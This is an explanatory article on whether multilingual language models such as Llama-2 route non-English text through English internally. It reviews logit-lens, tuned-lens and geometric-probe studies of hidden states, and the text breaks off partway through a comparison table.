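# Do multilingual language models process other languages through English?

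## How a multilingual model turns text into numbers and back

A multilingual language model is a computer program that continues text in more than one language. Companies train most of the large ones on text that is overwhelmingly English, yet the models also answer questions and converse in many other languages. One explanation that has spread well beyond the research field is that the model translates its input into English, works out a reply in English, and then translates the reply. In the last few years, researchers have begun to test this explanation by examining the numbers inside the models.

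Meta trained Llama-2, a family of models it released in 2023, mostly on English text. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that the training text was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. It totalled two trillion tokens (a token, the unit of text a model reads and writes, can be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte), so the Chinese share was about 2.6 billion tokens. That may well be enough to learn Chinese vocabulary and grammar, but there was about 690 times as much English. A model that had to learn geography and arithmetic separately in each language should be much worse in Chinese. Llama-2 handles Chinese well enough to suggest that something it learned from English text carries over.

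### From a French sentence to the next word

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B, a later model of the same family, the French fragment "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"). The model continued with "eau au calme du lac", slightly clumsy French for the calm water of the lake. The dispute is about what the model does between reading "l'" and producing "eau". All models in the family follow the same steps, but the sizes below are for Llama-2.

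A tokenizer, a fixed procedure that runs before the model, first cuts the fragment into tokens. It usually keeps short, frequent words such as "sur" whole, but may split a longer one such as "naviguait" into several tokens. How often a word stays whole depends on the language. Llama-2's tokenizer kept 55% of the French words that Wendler and colleagues used in their tests as single tokens, but only 13% of the Russian ones.

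Each token then receives its first vector, a list of numbers. The model stores a table with one list for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and in the largest Llama-2 each list has 8,192 numbers. A token starts with the same list in every sentence. The token "an" occurs in English, French and German and starts with the same numbers in all three, so the model has to work out the language from the surrounding text.

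The lists next pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama-2 and 80 in the largest. A layer does not replace a list. It computes an adjustment and adds it:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that stands for the token at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the entry from the table. The function $f_j$ is the computation that layer $j$ learned in training. Its inputs are the hidden states at position $i$ and at every earlier position, so "bateau" and "naviguait" can influence the hidden state at "l'". Some of what the early layers do is reassemble words that were split into several tokens. For a 2025 report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced a French prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They saw the pieces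 of the word "contraire" ("opposite") combine to activate internal features that also respond to other languages.

The position to watch is the last one. At the start its hidden state describes the token just read, "l'". By the top of the stack the same list of numbers has to do another job, which is to predict the token that comes next. The unembedding, the model's last step, multiplies the final hidden state by a large matrix to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

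$$P(x_{i+1}=t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_i) = \frac{e^{z_{i,t}}}{\sum_s e^{z_{i,s}}}, \qquad z_i = U h_i^{(m)}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the next token, $x_{i+1}$, is $t$, given the tokens $x_1$ to $x_i$. $U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, and $m$ is the number of layers. $z_{i,t}$ is the score of token $t$ at position $i$, and $e$ is the constant 2.718…. The sum runs over every token $s$ in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. A token whose score is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. After producing "eau", the model appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token.

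Training adjusts the table, the layers and the unembedding until the final predictions match real text, but it doesn't directly constrain the states in between. A hidden state in the middle layers could resemble French, English or no human language, as long as the last layer produces "eau". The model's design therefore can't tell us whether it processes French through English. But because hidden states have the same length at every layer, researchers can apply the unembedding early and see which token comes out. This method, called the logit lens, supplied the first direct evidence about English in the middle layers.

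### What earlier models had shown

Researchers asked whether languages share anything inside a model before they asked about English. Their test case was multilingual BERT, or mBERT, which appeared in November 2018 (*How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?*, 2022). mBERT is an encoder, which means it turns text into hidden states for other programs to use and does not write replies. It learned from the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) point out in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that nothing in its training marked which language a text was in or encouraged translations of a sentence to have similar hidden states.

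The languages still converged to some extent. Pires and colleagues trained mBERT further on Urdu sentences with labels for nouns, verbs and so on, then tested it on Hindi, which uses another script. It labelled 91% of the Hindi words correctly without having seen any labelled Hindi. From English to Japanese the figure was only 49%, which they suggest is due to the difference in word order. They also took 5,000 pairs of English and German sentences, averaged each sentence's hidden states into one vector, and calculated the average step from an English vector to its German counterpart. When they added this step to an English sentence's vector, the nearest German vector was the correct translation more than half the time at all but the bottom layers, though accuracy declined again in the last few. A single fixed step could not do this if mBERT represented English and German in unrelated ways,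 and it would be unnecessary if mBERT represented them identically. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, likewise split mBERT's representations into a language-specific and a language-neutral component.

To find where in the model this sharing arises, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, replaced the learned values in selected layers of mBERT with random numbers, then trained the model to parse English sentences. When they reset layers 1 and 2, its score on English fell by about one point, while its average score on other languages fell by almost 16. Resetting the top two of its twelve layers barely lowered either score. They concluded that the lower layers align the languages and the upper layers perform the task. The model's representations of translated sentences were most similar at layer 5. An earlier study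 by Singh and colleagues had found no such alignment on a different task, and Muller and colleagues did not resolve the conflict.

The suspicion that multilingual models work through English had a practical origin. Models did worse in other languages, and a common remedy was to translate the question into English with a separate system before giving it to the model. *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the improvement came from the separate system, since such systems learn from large amounts of paired text that the language model never saw. Each model translated the questions into English itself and then answered its own translations. Average accuracy over five sets of tasks, from common-sense reasoning to school mathematics, rose in all seven models. It rose from 43.1% to 46.6% in the largest LLaMA (Llama-2's predecessor),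 but by only 0.3 points in the smallest XGLM, a family designed to be multilingual. Using a dedicated translation system still gave better results, though its advantage shrank as the models grew.

This result suggests that a model's abilities are only partly available from other languages. It does not prove that models work in English internally. If anything, it points to a less complete process, since a model that already converted every question fully into English internally should gain little from doing so again in writing. LLaMA's mathematics results support that reading. Although its training was mainly in English, the largest version solved 15.5% of word problems put to it directly in a multilingual test, against 0.8% for the largest XGLM, and self-translation still added a little. However, all five datasets were produced by human translation, which can favour methods that translate,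 and some of the non-English prompts came from Google Translate. Such material is common in the field, and *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) lists translation from English among the factors that reinforce the English slant of multilingual datasets. Translating into English nevertheless remains a practical approach. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) still describes an English advantage on question answering and reasoning, and examines partial translation and bilingual prompts.

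### Three hypotheses about the middle layers

Schut and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. One is that processing centres on English, or on whichever language dominated the training text. The strong form of this view is the English pivot, in which the model carries non-English input through English or English-like internal states before it answers. If so, the hidden state that leads to the output "eau" should at some stage resemble "water" more than "eau". Steering hidden states towards a topic should work best when the adjustment is computed from English text, even if the output is French. And a model trained mostly on Chinese should have Chinese-like internal states where Llama-2 has English-like ones. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026), summarising earlier work, describes a shared space built around the predominant training language,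 which is usually but not always English.

Alternatively, the model may work in a space that isn't tied to any language. The English sentence about the boat and its French translation would then lead to much the same state, and the model would record the output language separately. No language should have an advantage, so a push computed from French or Mandarin should work about as well as one computed from English. An experimenter should also be able to change the language of the answer without changing its content.

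The remaining possibility is that a model processes each language separately. The internal states for a French sentence should then resemble those for other French sentences more than those for its translations, at every layer, and a skill learned in one language should not transfer to another. mBERT's transfer from Urdu to Hindi contradicted this strict version before anyone studied Llama's internal states. A milder version remains plausible, in which some parts of a model serve single languages, particularly near the input and the output.

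The English-centred and language-neutral views are harder to distinguish than they look. Wendler and colleagues propose, roughly, that all languages share one space of meanings, but that within it the meaning of "water" lies closer to the English word than to French "eau" or German "Wasser". Schut and colleagues cite that paper as evidence for the language-neutral hypothesis, while the Anthropic researchers call it an intermediate stance. Wendler and colleagues allow that English could still count as a pivot, "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". All three groups are describing the same results, so they must differ partly in how they understand the question.

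### What "thinks in English" can mean

The popular form of the claim comes from a 2023 ERR News article by Rait Piir, which Wendler and colleagues quote. It says the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". Read literally, this means the model chooses an English word, such as "water", in its middle layers, and the later layers translate it into Estonian. Evidence for this would be an English token that appears when a researcher applies the unembedding to a middle layer.

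Processing text "through English" can also mean that the hidden states for Estonian text lie close to those for English text, whatever token they would produce. This can be true without the states producing English tokens, and vice versa, because a token's score in the formula above depends only on how far the hidden state points along that token's row of $U$. Any part of the state at right angles to all those rows changes no score, but later layers can still use it, and it may record which language the text is in, among other things. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) point out in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* that a real model's hidden state can be closest to one language's cluster but yield words of another language.

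The most ambitious reading of the claim that a model thinks in English is that it uses English concepts. English has one verb, "know", where French has "savoir" for facts and "connaître" for people and places. A model that used English concepts would blur the two in its middle layers and pick a verb only near the end. Finding English tokens or English-like geometry in those layers would not establish this, because the distinction could survive in directions that the unembedding does not pick up. Wendler and colleagues raise the possibility, citing psychological research on how languages differ in their treatment of time and emotion, but leave it to future work. Their own prompts could hardly have detected it, because they chose words such as "flower", "snow" and "mountain" for being single tokens in both Chinese and English, and the two languages scarcely differ on what counts as a flower.

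## Logit-lens evidence for English in the middle layers

The blogger nostalgebraist described the logit lens in 2020, and Wendler and colleagues used it to study multilingual models in 2024. The method applies the model's own unembedding matrix, $U$, to the hidden states of earlier layers, so it requires no additional training.

### "Flower" before 花

Wendler and colleagues illustrate the method with a short vocabulary list that contains no English. The first four lines each give a French word and its Chinese translation, such as "neige" and 雪 (snow). The fifth gives "fleur" and the label 中文 ("Chinese"), then ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be 花 (flower).

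A researcher runs the prompt through Llama-2-7B once and saves the hidden state at that quotation mark after each of the 32 layers. The researcher then applies the unembedding to each state and notes the most probable token. In the middle layers this token is "flower", and at the last layer it is the correct answer, 花.

Training fits the unembedding only to hidden states from the last layer, so readouts from earlier layers need careful interpretation. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, warns that such readouts can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and limits its analysis to the last ten layers. If the lens produces gibberish at layer 5, for example, we learn little about that layer. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer to address this problem, but Wendler and colleagues decided against it because it is trained to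 reproduce the final output. It would therefore learn to turn an English-like state into 花, erasing the signal they were looking for.

### Words whose language is certain

One word is weak evidence, so Wendler and colleagues repeated the logit-lens reading over many prompts. They needed answers that were obvious and belonged to only one language. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, and found 139, mostly nouns. For the pair 花 and "flower", for example, the probability of each answer is the probability of its token. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because other tokens also receive some probability.

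For German, French and Russian, they translated the words with DeepL, a machine translation service, and dropped any that began with the same token as its English counterpart. For example, they dropped "photographier" because it shares "photo" with "photograph". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of these take several tokens, so they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. For "flower", the sum includes "f", "fl" and "flow".

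The team used the words in three tasks. The translation task follows the pattern of the "fleur" prompt. In the repetition task, each line contains a word twice in the same language, and the model supplies the last repeat. In the cloze task, the model fills in the missing word in a sentence, such as one about something that grows in gardens and is given as a gift. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and DeepL translated them. With Chinese as the output language, the team had 353 translation prompts, from German, French and Russian, and 139 prompts for each of the other two tasks. They ran every prompt on Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

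The translation and cloze tasks showed the same pattern at all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English counterpart had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and jumped in the last five layers. Answers in French, German and Russian followed the same pattern, as did Chinese answers in Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family.

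In the repetition task, the probability of English still rose first when the word was German, French or Russian, though less markedly. This is surprising because copying a word shouldn't require understanding it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model needs some semantic processing to recognise that the task is copying. When the word was Chinese, the probabilities of English and Chinese rose together. Tokenization may explain this exception, since every Chinese word was a single token. But Estonian behaved much like Chinese in this task, and only one of its 99 words was a single token.

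Llama-2's training data contains very little Estonian, and Llama-2-7B answered none of the Estonian cloze questions correctly. The correct Estonian answer had a probability slightly above zero in the middle layers, where the lens decoded English, but this had disappeared by the last layer. The effect is tiny, but it could mean that the model found the answer and then couldn't express it. Wendler and colleagues think the model might have scored higher if they had accepted synonyms or asked human experts to write the sentences.

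### Concepts or English words

So far the results fit the popular story, in which the model settles on "flower" and then translates it. Wendler and colleagues came to a different view after examining the hidden states as points in space. Since the readout misses whatever lies at right angles to the rows of $U$, they measured how much of a hidden state lies in directions that produce scores, and named the quantity token energy:

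$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{U}h\rVert^2 / \lVert h\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}\rVert_F^2}$$

$\hat{U}$ is the unembedding matrix with every row scaled to length one, and $v$ is the vocabulary size, 32,000 tokens. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and each token's row. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The denominator is the same average for pairs of token rows. A hidden state that aligns with the token rows as closely as a typical token's row does has an energy of 1, or 100%, and one at right angles to every row has an energy of 0.

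The measure is one of degree because the rows of $U$ fill the space unevenly. They span all 8,192 dimensions of the largest model, so no direction is at right angles to every row. But a quarter of the principal components (the directions along which the rows vary most) account for half of the variance.

In the 70B model translating into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues found three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Leading language |
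|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary. About 15 bits would mean that all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, while 1 to 2 bits is equivalent to an even choice among two to four tokens. In layers 41 to 70, the readout concentrates on very few tokens, with English in the lead, but the hidden state is hardly closer to the token embeddings than it was in the earlier layers, where the readout was noise. An energy of 20% means that the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token embeddings is only 4% of the average among the token embeddings themselves. If the model first produced the word "flower" and then translated it, one would expect the hidden state to have moved towards the token embeddings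 by these layers. It moves towards them only in the last ten layers, where the readout also switches to Chinese.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the early layers assemble the input into meaningful units, which have little bearing yet on the next token. They suggest that the middle layers then represent a concept, along with information about the context and the target language, and that English words lie closer to this concept than Chinese words because the model saw so much more English in training. In their explanation, the last layers select a word in the target language and discard information that is no longer useful.

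An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce English readouts without any English in the state. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for the meaning "flower" and one for language, where negative is English and positive is Chinese. Let the row for "flower" be (0.8, −0.6) and the row for 花 be (0.6, 0.8). A state of (10, 0) encodes the meaning but no language. It gives "flower" a score of 8 and 花 a score of 6, which makes the English word about seven times as probable. If a later layer adds 5 in the Chinese direction, the state becomes (10, 5), the scores become 5 and 10, and 花 becomes more probable. The model translates nothing in this example, and "flower" scores higher at first only because its row lies closer to the meaning axis.

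Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model's common language is concepts, and that these concepts are biased towards English. The low token energy in the middle layers fits that account but doesn't prove it. It shows that a hidden state there consists mostly of something other than a prediction of the next token, but not that the remainder is common to all languages. Some of it could be specific to English. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they understand little about the structure of this concept space. They also drew a two-dimensional map on which the hidden states pass through a cluster of English tokens on their way to a Chinese one. The map's distances come from the lens's own probabilities, so it isn't separate evidence.

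### Whole sentences

Each of these prompts had one correct answer, usually a noun. To see what happens in ordinary writing, Schut and colleagues had four models complete open-ended sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, with 720 sentences from each model. According to the paper's summary of the models' documentation, Gemma-2-27B was trained mainly on English, Mixtral-8x22B on five main languages, Llama-3.1-70B on eight and Aya-23-35B on 23.

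For each word that a model wrote, Schut and colleagues checked whether its English equivalent appeared among the tokens decoded from the hidden states. They gave GPT-4o the list of decoded English words and asked it to pick the closest match and grade it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). A word counted as routed through English if the grade was at least 4. In the Dutch examples given with the instructions, "turned" gets a 5 as a match for "bleek" ("turned out"), and "vessel" gets a 3 for "vaas" ("vase"). The team checked 100 of the grades by hand.

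In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued the Dutch fragment "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"). English words appeared in the hidden states for the noun "fruit", the verb "kweken" ("to grow") and a pronoun, but "and" did not appear before the conjunction "en". The word "growing" also appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", which hints that the model may prepare some words in advance.

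The larger sample bore this out. All four models often routed nouns and verbs through English. In Aya-23-35B and Llama-3.1-70B, however, function words (prepositions, articles, conjunctions and the like) seldom took that route. "It thinks in English and then translates" is therefore a poor description of how these two models produce a sentence. A good part of the grammar seems to appear in the output language directly. The share of all words that each model routed through English was:

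| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Schut and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences: the variety of languages in the training data and the size of the model. Gemma has the highest average and Aya the lowest, which fits the training-data explanation. But Mixtral routed more French and German through English than Llama did, even though the two languages were major training languages for both models. Llama's lowest figure is also for Dutch, which isn't among its eight listed languages. Size alone doesn't account for the differences either, because Aya is half as large as Llama and has a lower average.

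Words spelled the same in two languages also make the results harder to interpret. "Water" is both Dutch and English, so a decoded "water" could belong to either language, and the same goes for "fruit" in the example above. Wendler and colleagues removed such words beforehand. Schut and colleagues kept them and marked the portion of each result that these words could explain. Of the 75 words they used to build their prompts, 14 have the same spelling in English and Dutch, and about as many do in English and French. The Mandarin column is the most informative because none of the words are spelled the same in Mandarin and English, so shared spelling cannot explain its shares of between 0.41 and 0.71.

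The shares are still rough estimates. A word counts as routed if any of the decoded English words is close enough in meaning, whatever its probability, so a longer list is more likely to contain a match by chance. A share of 0.41 means that 41% of words had such a match, not that English was the most probable language in 41% of cases. This measure is more lenient than comparing the probabilities of "flower" and 花.

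### One readout, two conclusions

In both papers, the logit lens shows English before the output language for content words, but the interpretations differ. Wendler and colleagues infer a concept space that leans towards English, while Schut and colleagues infer that models make semantic decisions in a space close to English and handle function words in the language of the prompt.

The choice of test material explains some of the difference between these conclusions. A test made up mostly of nouns couldn't have revealed that function words behave differently. Schut and colleagues add that a prompt with one correct answer concentrates probability on a single token, while an open sentence leaves many options. They also note that a model may encode a concept in one representation but use another when it writes. But the main reason is that the two papers rely on evidence other than the logit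 lens. Wendler and colleagues reject a literal English pivot based on token energy, while Schut and colleagues conclude that the space is not language-neutral because steering vectors computed from English text worked best, even when the output was in another language.

In the invented example above, a state with no language component and a state that encodes the English word would both decode as "flower", so the logit lens cannot distinguish them. It shows only that the middle layers of these models favour English vocabulary for content words.

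### Other models and later studies

The effect is not universal. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found English in the middle layers of Mistral-7B but not in those of Qwen1.5, a family whose training did not centre on English. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), Trinley, Nakai and colleagues looked for the answer and its synonyms in 13 languages at once instead of comparing only English with the target. During translation, Aya-23-8B, a smaller version of the model that Schut and colleagues tested, activated languages related to those in the task instead of depending on English alone. Llama 3 and other models trained mostly in one language relied on a single pivot language. Aya's low shares in the table above might therefore call for some caution, since a search for English words alone would miss processing through Dutch or German.

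*OpenSeal* (2026) repeated the Chinese cloze test at successive training checkpoints of two 7B models, one trained on multilingual text and the other only on parallel data (texts paired with their translations). At every checkpoint, neither language had a meaningful probability below layer 20. English was clearly dominant around layer 24, and Chinese became dominant in later layers. English had a higher probability in the model trained on parallel data, especially in layers 30 and 31. Training on paired translations may tie other languages more closely to English, but two models are too few to establish that.

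*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) gives a more detailed profile by adding up the probability of whole classes of tokens instead of following one correct word. In one test, the prompts go from English to Nynorsk, a written standard of Norwegian. Tokens in Latin script held about half of the probability up to layer 15, then 0.81 at layer 17 and 0.94 at layer 19. The share of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the share of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 0.10 or less until layer 23, then reached 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. Characters that distinguish closely related languages also separated only from layer 24. The study concludes that the model first defaults to English and the Latin script, and shifts to the requested language later.

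The English function words here need not conflict with Schut and colleagues' finding that such words rarely go through English, because the two studies measure different things. Schut and colleagues looked for the English equivalent of the particular word that the model went on to write, while the other study added up the weight on any English function word, whether or not it would fit the sentence. A general lean towards English could put a lot of weight on "the" and "of" without either being the source of a Norwegian word. Some of the English in the middle layers may also simply come from the prompt, since the source language in these tests is English. Wendler and colleagues avoided this in their main translation test by using only German, French and Russian as source languages. Bayazit and colleagues also ran translation tests with English as neither source nor target, but kept it as a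 candidate for the internal language.

Researchers also differ in how they assign a token to a language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to the first token of the reasoning that three models, including Qwen-3 and the Japanese model Swallow, write before they answer. The study could distinguish only English from non-English tokens because Chinese and Japanese share so many characters. It describes its readouts as suggestive rather than causal evidence. *LinguaMap* (2026) handles ambiguous fragments by taking the top token at every position of the output, joining the pieces into whole words at each layer, and running a language identifier on them. This makes the labels more reliable, but a middle layer that produces no complete words is hard to classify. All these studies required access to the model's internal numbers, so they provide little direct evidence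 about commercial models whose developers keep those numbers private.

### Does a steady internal language help?

In *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) expected that a model that relies on one language internally might do worse when something disrupts its use of that language. They tested Qwen2.5, Gemma3 and LLM-jp-3 (a model trained on Japanese and English) on word translation and on questions about geography and culture, such as who the prime minister of Japan is. Every question had a single-token answer. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the team kept only those for which it gave the same answer when asked again, leaving 2,000 for each setting.

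To disturb the models, they inserted long passages about the culture and history of Japan, China or the English-speaking world, in the language concerned, with an instruction to act accordingly. These passages filled between 20% and 100% of the maximum input length. The team then used the lens and a language identifier to see which language led at each layer in the upper half of the model, and computed a score for each language $v$:

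$$\text{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_l w_l \, KL_{l,l+1}}{\sum_l w_l}, \qquad w_l = \left(P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v}\right)\cdot \mathbb{1}\!\left(v^*_{l+1} \neq v\right)$$

$P_{l,v}$ is the probability of language $v$ at layer $l$, and $v^*_{l+1}$ is the leading language one layer up. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when that language is not $v$. $KL_{l,l+1}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted tokens change between the two layers. The model's Latent Language Consistency Score is the lowest score among Japanese, Chinese and English, and a low value is supposed to mean a steady internal language. Because the formula is an average, it reflects how abrupt the changes are at the steps it includes, not the number of those steps.

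If a steady internal language helps, the score should correlate negatively with accuracy. LLM-jp-3 often showed this pattern. On English questions about geography and culture with English filler, its correlation was −0.97, but Gemma3's was +0.98, contrary to the prediction. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that a consistent internal language is not always necessary for good performance, because models adapt to the target language in the last layers.

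The data support a weaker claim. Each correlation rests on five points, one for each amount of filler. For Gemma3, accuracy fell from 0.29 to 0.12 as the English filler grew, but the score rounded to 0.02 at every length, so the correlation of +0.98 reflects tiny differences in the score. Longer filler probably hurts accuracy whatever language the model uses internally. On the Japanese and Chinese questions about geography and culture, which are of most interest here, Qwen2.5 and Gemma3 answered at most 2% correctly, so there is almost no variation in accuracy to correlate with the score.

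Other results suggest that which language a model uses internally matters more than how steadily it uses it. *Getting More from Less* reports that training Mistral-7B further on translation into English increased both the amount of English in its middle layers and the probability of the correct answer. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) compares how a model ranks the same answer choices in different languages, layer by layer. It links processing in separate language-specific spaces, rather than a shared one, to inconsistent answers and to knowledge that fails to carry over between languages. A model could work steadily in Japanese from the first layer to the last, score well on consistency, and still miss a fact it had learned only from English text.

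## What other probes find in the same layers

The English that the logit lens finds in Llama-2's middle layers could come from the model or from the lens itself. The lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary, and it misses any information in a hidden state that doesn't affect those tokens' scores. Researchers have since tried other probes, which are methods for reading information from inside a model. Some also return words, while others compare the positions of hidden states or look for neurons that matter to particular languages. Their results differ on how much English is present.

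### What the logit lens adds

The logit lens leaves out what the later layers add to a hidden state, which amounts to setting those additions to zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) calls zero a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add much the same thing to every state, the unembedding has been trained on states that include it and may decode a state without it into nonsense.

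To measure the resulting bias, they averaged each token's probability over many texts, once with the lens at a middle layer and once at the model's output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. The lens evidently favours some tokens regardless of the text. In more than half of the layers of OPT-125M and the multilingual model BLOOM, it often returned the token the model had just read. A French prompt would then yield French tokens even if the model were working in another language.

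This general bias toward English tokens would inflate any estimate of how much English a layer contains. It could explain why "flower" outscores 花 just before the model writes 花, which is the part of the result that concerns English. But it can't explain why the lens picks "flower" rather than "table", so the state must already contain something about flowers.

### The tuned lens and the risk of erasing English

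Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, adjusts each hidden state before decoding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_j(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_j h + b_j)$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state from layer $j$. The list of numbers $b_j$ stands in for what the later layers would have added, and the matrix $A_j$ compensates for differences in how layers represent the same information. Training adjusts only $A_j$ and $b_j$, so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens showed much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better. Belrose and colleagues also found that the directions that most affect the tuned lens's predictions tend to strongly affect the model's output.

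That training target is why Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens. The invented example from the previous section, with one coordinate for the meaning "flower" and one for language, shows the risk. Suppose a middle state is (10, 1), with a slight lean towards Chinese. The logit lens gives "flower" a score of 7.4 and 花 a score of 6.8, so the top word is English. If the tuned lens multiplies the language coordinate by five, the state becomes (10, 5), the scores become 5 and 10, and the top word is Chinese.

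The logit lens and the tuned lens read the same state. The logit lens shows which word the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The tuned lens shows that the state already contains enough information to recover the output language. A model that passed through English could still give a Chinese reading on the tuned lens if its state also encoded the output language.

### Hidden states as clouds

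A geometric probe avoids the vocabulary altogether. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, ran the same 100 sentences in each of nine languages through two models and collected a hidden state for every word at every layer. They reduced these states to the directions that account for 98% of their variance. Then they described each language's states as a cloud with a centre and a spread, using the bell-shaped distribution known as a Gaussian. The nine clouds together make up a Gaussian mixture. For any hidden state $h$, the probe computes how probable it is that each cloud produced it:

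$$P(T \mid h) = \frac{N(h;\,\mu_T, \Sigma_T)}{\sum_L N(h;\,\mu_L, \Sigma_L)}$$

$N$ is the Gaussian density, $\mu_T$ and $\Sigma_T$ are the centre and spread of the cloud for language $T$, and the sum runs over all nine languages. If the state for a French word has a probability of 0.9 for English, it looks like the state for an English word, whatever token it would decode to.

The two models were mGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, and a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion. In both, the clouds were distinct in the early and late layers and overlapped in the middle ones. Shani and Basirat scored each language by the average probability that a word from another language belonged to its cloud. In the middle layers, most scores were about 0.1, and English did not stand out. They concluded that the models form a shared space and do not translate into a dominant language.

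An even split among nine languages would give each a probability of 0.11, so we would expect scores of about 0.1 if the probe could hardly tell the languages apart. The scores therefore don't support Shani and Basirat's suggestion that each language takes a tenth of the others' words. The probe still found some trace of language, since it gave a word's own language the highest probability in 41% to 93% of cases, depending on the language and the model.

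Shani and Basirat expected a dominant language to attract words from all the others. English attracted fewer than 5% of any other language's words in mGPT, and fewer than 3% in BLOOM. Hindi attracted between 15% and 35% in mGPT. It is implausible that mGPT processes Portuguese through Hindi, and Shani and Basirat suspect that Hindi's script, punctuation and tokenization are responsible. If so, similar features could also lead a probe to single out English.

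The probe also cannot distinguish an English pivot from a space that belongs to no language. If a model converted every French sentence into the state of its English translation, the French cloud would describe those same states and lie on top of the English one. The probe would then divide the probability between the two, as it would in the language-neutral case. Also, English made up only about 30% of BLOOM's training text, so weak English dominance in that model would not contradict the findings for Llama-2.

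### Three probes on the same hidden states

In September 2026, Bayazit and colleagues published a direct comparison of the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture. They covered up to 12 models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 27 languages. They ranked the models by accuracy on INCLUDE, a multilingual question-answering test, because developers seldom publish the full mix of languages in their training data.

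The first experiments used tasks where the correct word is known. On more than 16,000 translation prompts in nine languages, Llama-2-7B often gave the English word a relatively high probability, even when English was neither the source nor the target language. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, which scored highest of the three on the INCLUDE benchmark. Because the same method gave different results for different models, it is hard to dismiss the English signal as an artefact.

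Ordinary text has no list of correct words to check against, so the team generated short continuations from the middle layers and ran a language identifier on them. They used 882 INCLUDE prompts in ten non-English languages and took hidden states from the middle of each prompt. The results therefore apply to the stage when the model is still processing the question, and it could use a different language to find the answer.

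The logit lens gave English a substantially larger share here than in the tasks with known answers. The tuned lens and the mixture probe both moved probability towards the prompt's language, the mixture probe most clearly between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. In Llama-3.1, the logit lens still showed a strong English share at a depth where the mixture probe already favoured the prompt's language. In Apertus, both probes gave English little probability.

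Bayazit and colleagues also tracked two quantities through the layers. Dominance is the probability of the leading language. The pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the leading language differs from the language of the prompt. With the mixture probe, the models differed in ways that their INCLUDE scores do not predict:

| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | What the mixture probe showed |
|---|---|---|
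| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | Dominance drops near the start and recovers later; pivots to English and to other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | High dominance in almost every layer |
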